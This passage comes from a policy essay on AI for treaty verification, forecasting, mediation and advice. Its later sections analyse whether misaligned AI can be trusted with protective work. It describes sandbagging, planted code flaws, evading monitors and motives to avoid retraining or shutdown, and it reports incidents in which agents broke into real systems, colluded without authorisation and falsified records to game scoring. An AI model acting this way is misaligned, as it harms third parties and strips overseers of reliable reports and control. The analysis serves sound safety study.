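| 40% | 92% | more than 99% |

If AI doubled the monthly chance of detection from 20% to 40%, it would help about as much as seven extra months of breakout time. But a slow response can waste this gain. If governments took six months to respond to the eight-month project, they would have only two months to find it, and even the better monitoring would detect it 64% of the time.

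These figures are correct only if each month brings an independent chance of detection, but a site that inspectors missed in January may be equally well hidden in June. Suppose half of all secret projects have a 40% chance of detection each month and the other half are impossible to detect. The average chance in the first month is still 20%, but the chance of catching a project within a year is only 50%, not 93%. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as interviews, may therefore help more than repeating the same satellite search with a better AI.

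Whether a 67% chance is enough depends on what a government could gain or lose by cheating. One that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance might accept those odds, especially if it thought its rival was cheating too. It would be less tempted if detection led to a prompt and severe response.

Countries can also lengthen the breakout time by leaving potential cheats with few chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A run that would occupy a tenth of a country's chips for three months would take 30 months if the country could hide only 1% of its chips. But if better methods later cut the computing needed to a third, it would take ten months. The agreement would become less stable even if inspectors worked as well as before, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well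 as chips.

### AI 2040's figures

The AI Futures Project thinks this kind of checking would be fairly cheap. It estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. It puts the cost of the first set of checking hardware at less than $10 billion. After that, the hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion one. If these estimates are right, the cost would be small compared with the value of several extra years.

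The remaining 1% could still matter. If there were 10 million AI chips, 1% would be 100,000, and training a frontier model takes thousands. Most of these chips would belong to many small owners, so a government that wanted to secretly train a model would have to collect them without anybody noticing. AI 2040 also argues that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open projects, which would have far more computing power and publish their research. This argument is weaker for a full halt, because a secret project could gain a lead with the same number of chips if everybody else had stopped.

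Critics of the plan are more worried about what people will do with the evidence. Inspectors can count chips, but somebody has to judge whether missing ones point to a clerical mistake or a secret project. Regulators would also have to decide whether a developer has made a good enough case that its next model is safe. No device can check that they judge honestly, and they may be under great pressure to approve the model. The plan's own examples of how it could fail include officials deferring too much to companies and leaders underestimating a risk because they want to go ahead.

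More rules wouldn't completely solve this, since people have to interpret the rules too. AI could help by giving both governments an independent reading of the same evidence, but they could ignore it as easily as they could ignore a human expert.

### Spying and false alarms

Inspection also gives governments new ways to spy. Inspectors may learn a chip's design, a company's training methods or which customers use its data centre. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise countries to build AI data centres away from military bases and ordinary computing, which would let inspectors look closely at the AI chips without coming near other secrets. An enemy could also use the registry, a complete list of a country's AI data centres, to choose targets.

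A country that fears spying may limit inspections so tightly that they can't detect much. The AI inspector could ease this conflict, but until both sides trust one, governments have to decide how much secrecy to give up for a better chance of catching violations. They may accept bandwidth limits more readily than code inspections because the limits expose fewer secrets, even though inspectors would learn less.

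A false alarm is most dangerous when the breakout time is short. Suppose an AI reports that a data centre is training a forbidden model. The accused government denies it but refuses to show its code, as it might whether it was guilty or protecting secrets. Its rival could lose the chance to stop a real violation if it waits for better evidence, but it may start a war over a false alarm if it attacks the data centre.

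Countries can reduce this danger by agreeing in advance what response each kind of alarm justifies. An odd power reading might lead to a question within a day, and an unsatisfactory answer might lead to an inspection within a week. Only evidence from several independent sources would justify sanctions or stronger action. They could also agree that the suspected site must pause its work during the inspection, which would give inspectors more time without adding to the danger. Frequent pauses would be expensive, so both sides would need some protection against accusations meant only to cause delay.

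### Where the United States and China stand

The American and Chinese governments are discussing AI, but they have not announced an agreement to limit its development or to admit each other's inspectors. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The American announcement said that the next exchange would take place by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

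On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected America and China to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump said the next day that they had agreed to establish "joint guardrails", but he didn't say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

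Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard because inspectors would need to see inside weapons and command systems, where Harack and colleagues expect the strongest political resistance. Even with that access, inspectors might not be able to tell whether an officer had considered a decision or just pressed a button.

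Some recent policies could make a later agreement on data centres harder. On 16 November the United States tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad, and China objected. Bessent says China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it can still buy because it is trying to develop its own. If China succeeds, the United States will find it harder to track Chinese chips without access to Chinese factories. Trump has also said he won't let American companies build data centres abroad, but AI 2040 would put America's new ones in Mongolia.

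By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the promised November exchange had happened. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time this year, and that defence officials from the two countries held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November. Those talks and the planned incident channel could help contain a false alarm even without inspections. Agreeing on how to test models would be a useful next step, because inspectors can't settle whether a model breaks a limit until both countries accept the same test.

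## Whether AI advice improves institutional decisions and negotiation

Evidence that a country is cheating, or that a new virus is spreading, is of little use if officials misjudge it or can't agree on a response. Better advice could help a government recognise a danger months earlier, in time to prepare. It could keep a leader from making an irreversible mistake, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. It could also help rivals agree sooner to slow down.

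The benefit of AI is harder to measure in decision-making than in the other three protective tasks, because a government can't make the same decision twice, once with AI advice and once without. Suppose the advice raises the chance that two governments agree to a one-year pause from 20% to 25%. The advice then gains an average of 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 months, or about 18 days. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need roughly 1,100 comparable negotiations with the advice and another 1,100 without it, but there will be a handful at most. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller tasks that people can repeat and score.

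### Forecasting

An AI forecaster is usually a language model that searches the news, gathers data, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. The best ones combine models from several companies, which research different parts of a question and debate the answer.

On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus is a forecasting website, and its summer contest had hundreds of entrants, who forecast such things as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The developer of the winning system, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

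The cup doesn't necessarily attract the world's best forecasters. A stricter comparison scores a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten professionals on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Metaculus reports that the bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a score of −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant, but in the summer four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

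The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a similar claim in July. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The institute last collected their predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss each question and update their answers. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to be critical, but the institute also says its own comparison gets less reliable over time.

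Good Judgment also points out that in an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. A bot can score well by copying a market, but this doesn't help an official who wants to know whether a rival is hiding chips, because no market gives a reliable probability for that.

AI is probably about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't do much better than good human teams. But a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company can produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A ministry could ask about a thousand possible dangers for less than the price of one human forecast.

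Forecasts over several years are harder to judge because competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to be tested on them. Developers can give a bot old data and ask about events that have already happened, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests.

Forecasters also do unusually badly at predicting AI progress, the subject that matters most here. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. This summer they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 2026. Some experts think the underestimates are a single run of bad luck, because advances in AI tend to come together. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often something has happened before,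 works badly for AI. Telling a bot to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because the bot then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow from fast progress.

### Advice to officials

Officials usually want a conditional forecast, which compares what will happen if the government adopts a policy with what will happen if it doesn't. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year ago, it did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the top superforecasters.

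Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a government is considering whether to require licences for AI developers, and that dangerous and calm futures are equally likely:

| | Dangerous future | Calm future |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious incident without licences | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of a serious incident with licences | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that the government requires licences | 80% | 20% |

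Licences halve the risk in both futures. But the government mostly introduces them when things already look dangerous, so the average chance of an incident is 17% in futures with licences and 16% in those without:

with licences: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%

without licences: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

An official who looked only at these two numbers might reject a policy that works.

The solution is to compare the policy's effects separately in each kind of future. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team to work through but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see the effect. Researchers could test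 advice the same way, by having people play from the same position with and without it. Although a game leaves out most of what makes government hard, researchers can rerun decisions in it, which they can't do with real ones.

AI can also help officials judge what other people tell them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a reliability tracker that would collect a person's or organisation's public statements and pick out specific claims. It would check whether factual claims match the original sources, predictions came true and promises were kept. A regulator could use it to see how often an AI company's past safety assurances had held up.

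People would try to game the tracker by saying only dull, safe things or by deleting old predictions. Forethought suggests that the tracker also score how interesting people's claims are and record what they delete. The tracker could score a vague claim by averaging over its plausible meanings.

Another sketch describes software that marks misleading rhetoric as people read. An hour's reading might be 600 sentences. Making five calls to a model for each sentence, at 1,000 tokens per call, would use 3 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). That costs at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds, which is too much for casual reading but trivial for a briefing on a treaty. A simpler version would check whether a cited study supports the claim attached to it.

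Developers could build several of these tools now. Forethought thinks reliability tracking is more or less feasible and would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person assessed. It says early prototypes exist. Bots already write some of the notes that correct misleading posts on X, although human readers still decide which notes appear. Software that traces any claim through its sources to the original data would take more work, because it needs a large shared database.

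Persuading people to use and trust these tools may be harder than building them. Anyone with a bad record has a reason to call the tracker biased or launch a rival that scores them better, and some may sue. Forethought proposes letting anyone inspect the method. Forethought's *Strategic awareness tools design sketches*, in the same series, covers tools that would give organisations a more accurate picture of their own situation.

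### Negotiation and mediation

The best-known experiment on AI mediation is Google DeepMind's 2024 test of the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of statements, for example 32, that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election and shows the group the winning statements.

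The members rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the one they like best. The system uses the criticisms to produce a second set, and the group votes again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

Participants endorsed the AI system's statements more than those of human mediators, who took several minutes to write a statement while the AI took seconds. The simulated election contributed more to this higher endorsement than any other part of the system. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minority views slightly more weight than that. The researchers got similar results with a representative sample of the British population.

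The choice of voting rule would matter even more in a treaty negotiation. Suppose five countries rate two drafts on a ten-point scale. The first gets 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and the second gets 6 from every country. The first has the higher average, at 7.4, but the fifth country would refuse to sign it. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine could use a rule based only on the least satisfied member's rating, which would pick the second draft. But countries could manipulate such ratings by exaggerating how much they dislike a proposal. The later version uses rankings partly for this reason, since a country can rank a draft last but can't indicate how strongly it dislikes it.

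These experiments are good evidence that AI can find wording acceptable to people who disagree, but weak evidence that it can bring rival powers to an agreement. The participants were discussing public issues and had nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas governments bluff, keep secrets and face the consequences of what they sign. A good draft also doesn't help much when the delay comes from ratification or from doubts about whether the other side will comply, though automated inspection might one day address those doubts.

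Later work has tried to involve more people. The 2024 system could in principle combine thousands of opinions, but everyone still has to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could make consultation much faster. The American kidney-transplant system took 20 years and repeated rounds of public consultation to agree on a fairer way of allocating organs. But people may not change their own minds if AI representatives deliberate for them, and they may stop supporting an agreement they haven't argued through once it has unpopular consequences.

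Forethought's *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* include tools for fast facilitation. Forethought is more cautious about these than about its other tools. It thinks speeding up coordination technology in general could do harm, and it isn't yet confident which parts are most worth building.

### An adviser that can persuade

An AI that can explain a danger clearly to a minister can also persuade the minister to make a bad decision. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI has become in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

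In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

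The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed. Without these limits, the AI wrote almost 300 words at a time and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits.

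The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very poor at noticing which claims were false. So the ability to produce a lot of relevant information quickly, which makes an AI adviser useful, also seems to make it persuasive when it is wrong.

In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers. Nobody in the study was persuaded to act against their own interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor would not count the result against their prediction about persuasion, because they had excluded charitable giving from it.

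The persuasive effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months after the first three experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

The participants were online volunteers who talked for about 14 minutes with an unfamiliar AI that the researchers had told to persuade them. Officials have more at stake and colleagues who disagree with them. But an official might consult the same AI every day, which would give it many chances to renew a fading effect. One conversation can also be enough for some decisions. If an AI talks a minister out of a pause on the day of the vote, the minister's doubts ten months later won't change how they voted.

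The results also make the mediation experiment harder to interpret. Groups may have converged because their members understood one another better, or because the AI's writing persuaded them. In a treaty negotiation, whoever controlled the mediator might be able to shift the outcome without either side noticing.

The company that supplies an AI adviser may gain the most influence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if everyone has access to the same model, its developer can decide which positions it will argue for. For example, a government using an AI adviser to decide whether to regulate AI companies would be relying on a product made by one of them.

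Forethought proposes "flip tests" for this kind of bias. An official could show the AI two identical proposals, one attributed to its own developer and one to a competitor, and see whether it favours either. Governments could also make AI advisers write short memos and have someone else check the facts. The persuasion study suggests that keeping memos short would help, but short memos would leave out some information that officials need.

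### Whether governments will use it

Cotra worries that rules against using AI will leave regulators with slower tools than the companies they oversee. Suppose a company uses AI to prepare the safety documents for a new model every two months, while the regulator takes three months to review each set by hand. The regulator would fall another month behind with each new submission and would finish reviewing the sixth set eight months after receiving it.

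If a company can't release a model until the regulator has finished reviewing it, the review itself buys time. But a government under pressure to compete would probably tell the regulator to hurry, and the regulator could do that most easily by reading less. If the company can release the model without waiting, the regulator's findings arrive after the model has spread. AI could help the regulator keep up by checking calculations, comparing the documents with earlier ones and finding what the company left out.

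The regulator would still have to decide how far to trust the AI's work. Cotra described this problem for AI companies in her interview with 80,000 Hours. If people check everything, they become the bottleneck, but if they check nothing, they give the AI the power to take over. A regulator could reduce the problem by having people check a random sample of the AI's reviews, and every review where a mistake could let a dangerous model through.

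Governments should also measure whether a new tool saves time, rather than assume it does because staff like it. In the same interview, Cotra described a trial in which METR compared software developers working with and without AI and found that AI slowed them down. She didn't expect that result to last, and the models are much better now, but agencies could run the same kind of trial. They could give AI to some teams of inspectors first, plant known errors in the documents, and compare how many errors each team finds and how long it takes.

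Carlsmith's worry about dependence on AI also applies to officials. AI forecasters can explain their reasoning, which makes decision-makers more likely to listen, but officials who read a fluent explanation every morning may gradually stop forming their own views. An easy precaution is for officials to write down their own estimates before they see the AI's. Comparing both with what happened would keep officials in practice and show whether to trust their judgement or the AI's on a given subject.

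### Shared errors and secret deals

Institutions that take advice from the same AI may all make the same mistake, as may cyber defenders who all scan with the same model. Suppose five agencies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If they all rely on one AI that has a 10% chance of missing it, the chance is 10%. AI advice could therefore make each agency a little more accurate and still make it much more likely that they all miss the same danger.

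Buying from several suppliers would help only if their models made different mistakes. Forecasting models that all copy the same market prices would in effect provide a single forecast. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, market prices shifted to imply that American interest rates would stop rising. Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their estimates and were right, and it argues that an AI anchored to the market would have shifted with it. Forecasters have also long underestimated AI progress. This is more worrying, because if AI forecasting systems share that bias, governments that consult them could all prepare too late.

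Another risk is that coordination tools can help people make agreements that harm everyone else. An AI that searches for terms two governments can accept could also help companies fix prices, or help two AI developers agree on how little safety testing they can both get away with. Confidential negotiation makes it easier for governments to reveal what they would accept, but it also makes collusion harder to detect. For deals between companies, one safeguard is to require the AI to keep records that competition authorities can inspect. That may not be possible between governments, which are unlikely to accept an outside authority. A legislature would then have to judge whose interests an agreement serves after seeing only the finished text.

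## Whether the AI systems doing this work can be trusted with it

An AI that advises a government, repairs software, watches for danger or inspects a rival's data centre may be misaligned, and each of these jobs gives it some of what it would need to do harm. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to give AI a larger part in their safety work as it improves, Cotra told 80,000 Hours.

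### Why a misaligned system might do the work badly

Suppose a misaligned system has an aim that it could pursue better with more computing power and less supervision. Secure software would make it harder for the system to break out of its developer's computers, and a good monitor would catch it trying. A verified treaty might limit the chips it could use, and a well-advised government might decide to shut it down. If the system understands this, it has a reason to do protective work badly and to hide that it is doing so, because people who noticed would retrain or replace it.

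The system would have less reason to hold back on AI research, at least if it expected later systems to share its aim. AI capabilities could then advance at full speed while protective work fell behind without anyone knowing. That would be more dangerous than if the system did all its work equally badly.

An AI system could do excellent work for months, gain wider access as people came to trust it, and then sabotage a single task when it mattered most. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for such a system than for an ordinary tool.

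This argument assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the system has an aim beyond its current task, understands its situation well, and is consistent enough for its many copies to act alike. Strong defences might also serve the system's aim by protecting it against other AI systems with different aims. Leaving a flaw in a hospital's billing software helps the system only if it can use the flaw later.

But even a small chance of sabotage matters because of the access this work gives an AI. Carlsmith's "sweet spot" lasts only while the precautions hold. An AI that writes or runs those precautions can weaken them, so giving it this work could end the sweet spot early.

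### What people would notice

Open refusal is the easiest failure to notice. If an AI declines to scan a program for flaws, the maintainers lose time, but they know the program hasn't been scanned and can try another model.

Quiet underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is much harder to detect. Suppose an AI finds ten flaws in a program and reports nine. The report looks complete, and the maintainers don't know what a full effort would have produced. They could test the AI by planting 20 flaws of their own. If it leaves out one flaw in ten at random, the chance that it leaves out at least one of the planted flaws is:

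1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

If it leaves out only one flaw in 100, the chance falls to 18%. Missing a planted flaw proves little, because honest scanners miss some too. A system that can recognise the planted flaws could report all of them and still hide a real one.

When OpenAI's researchers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so undetected, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). It could also sometimes evade the company's monitors during simulated sabotage. So the ability already exists, though Astra was following instructions and might never do either unprompted.

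A planted weakness is worse than an unreported one because the AI adds a danger that wasn't there before. The AI might write a patch that fixes one flaw and introduces another that only it knows about. A careful reviewer could find the new flaw, but it would probably look like an ordinary programming mistake. The maintainers can repair it without knowing whether it was deliberate, but they need to know that before they decide whether to trust the AI's other 5,000 patches.

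Some systems already mislead people without being told to. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary of a METR report, counts deception in about 25 of 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour. Five of the 44 involved actions that could have fooled users even on closer review. In another example, an agent that had cheated on a task widened its stated margin of error to make the answer look plausible. METR studied known incidents, so these figures don't show how often AI deceives people in ordinary work.

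### Comparing the four tasks

| Task | Access the AI needs | How far people can check its work | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Source code, unfixed flaws, sometimes live systems | Well for a single repair, poorly for a claim that no flaws remain | It leaves or creates a flaw that a misaligned AI later uses |
| Monitoring | Logs and private messages, sometimes the power to stop other systems | Planted tests reveal common misses, but not a rare deliberate one | It ignores an attempt by other AI systems to take control |
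| Verification | A rival's code, model weights and chip records | Partly, by comparing its findings with physical evidence and a second inspector's | It approves a secret project, or its false accusation starts a war |
| Decision support | Confidential plans and regular contact with officials | Well for short-term forecasts, very poorly for advice on one-off decisions | It persuades a government to give up control it can't regain |

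A software repair is the easiest of these outputs to check because engineers can repeat the tests without trusting the AI. They run the attack on the old code, where it should succeed, and then on the repaired code, where it should fail. The program's existing tests show whether the repair has broken anything else. The maintainers can also withdraw a bad patch.

These tests can't show that the patch contains no new weakness. For the most critical code, programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that it meets a written specification. A proof gives much stronger assurance than tests, provided people wrote the right specification.

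Strategic advice is much harder to check, because bad advice often turns out well. Suppose an AI recommends releasing a model that has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and the advice looks sound. If the AI makes ten such recommendations and the risks are independent, the chance that its record still looks perfect is:

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

Officials might have no clear evidence against an AI adviser until its advice leads to disaster. They can examine its reasoning beforehand, but a capable adviser could argue convincingly for a bad recommendation.

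### The break-in at Hugging Face

Several incidents in 2026 are evidence of what capable AI agents do when a task goes badly. The largest began in July, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

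The agents were mostly trying to get a better score. Many had tasks that could not be completed in the intended way. They had found a way to work out the hidden data without using the specified flaw, but they expected the scoring program to check their method and reject the answer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's scoring program made no such check, so attacking another company did not improve the agents' scores.

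OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating to get a reward, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Training had probably made the cheating worse. One of the research model's training runs rewarded complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run.

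OpenAI also wasn't using the safeguards it applies to its public products or running the monitors that read a model's working notes. Staff had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about this. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

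Other agents did almost nothing to stop the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board as it grew quickly joined in, though their notes often acknowledged that this was outside their task. A few agents refused to take part. When Wijk and colleagues searched all the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had, they found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had done so.

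The investigators had to rely on an AI they couldn't fully trust. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records of what an agent had done. The falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments, and they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

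### Attacks on real targets in other tests

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs by three models in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. The internet connection was already open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation but set no limits on where they could look for the hidden data.

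The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the targets were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that uploading its malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

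Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that three uncontrolled cases can't establish it. In its July report, the company saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It thought the models had mostly done what the test asked while mistaking real systems for simulated ones. Such mistakes are still a serious concern for protective work, because a cyber defender that wrongly decides a real network is simulated could do great damage while trying to follow its instructions.

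The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in late July, when agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of its 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that some agents sent people malicious files or left behind accounts that later agents could reuse. The institute called one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

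The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet, and the institute also considers this a possible cause. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), all the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

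### Conflicting evidence on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI says Astra, its next major model after Sol, is better at staying within its authorised scope. According to the company's safety report on Astra, the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. On another OpenAI measure, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

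Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts these figures with independent tests in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on the maintainers of open-source software. Such attacks compromise one piece of software to reach everyone who depends on it. OpenAI describes the tests in its safety report but, as Socket points out, left them out of its launch announcement.

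Both sets of results may be accurate, because an agent can keep within its limits on one kind of task and exceed them on another. But a developer that saw only the 0% figure would have badly underestimated what Astra might do elsewhere. OpenAI also acknowledges that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

### Overreach and hostile aims

Together, these incidents are strong evidence that capable agents sometimes go far beyond what anybody asked, even after noting that they shouldn't. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", in which the agent tries to carry out the request, but by means the person never wanted.

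The evidence of hostile aims is much weaker. The OpenAI agents falsified records to fool an automated scoring program, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, describing an agent that "wasn't trying to break things". The incidents don't test the sabotage argument directly, because nobody had asked these agents to build defences that would later restrain them.

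Cotra finds the Hugging Face attack alarming anyway. She says that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group, and worked on projects that outlasted any one of them. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to run a secret operation inside an AI company, and that the operation could then recruit more capable models as the company built them. Her "halfway" is an impression that can't be measured. A full takeover would also include a sustained effort to deceive people, which the investigators didn't find.

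An AI can ruin protective work without having hostile aims. If it falsifies an inspection record to get a better score, it misleads the inspectors just as badly as if it wanted power. But the remedies differ. Developers can reduce overreach by setting clear limits and rewarding agents for stopping when a task is impossible, which OpenAI is now training its models to do. A system with hostile aims might learn to behave well in that training and wait for a better opportunity to act on them.

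### Precautions and what they cost

People can use AI for protective work without fully trusting it if they limit what it can do and check the results. Ordinary safeguards already help a lot. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, it found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But some of those safeguards also block legitimate security work, so defenders can't leave them all on.

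A developer can have a weaker model check a stronger one. The weaker model is better understood because people have had more time to study it, and it may not be capable of planning sabotage. But it may not understand the stronger model's best work. If it rejects every patch it can't follow, the maintainers lose some of the most valuable repairs, and if it approves them anyway, it isn't much of a check. Having the weaker model do all the work would avoid this problem but give up much of the benefit of better AI, such as the extra flaws that Mythos found for Mozilla.

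Several independent systems could also review the same work, so that a planted weakness would have to get past all of them. This takes more computing power and creates more false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of good patches, and a patch needs approval from all three, the share of good patches that they hold up is:

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%

That is a heavy burden when maintainers already can't keep up. The reviewers may not be independent either. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, yet copies of two different models joined the same attack. Reviewers from different companies would be less likely to share faults or aims, but the software's owner would have to show its code to each company.

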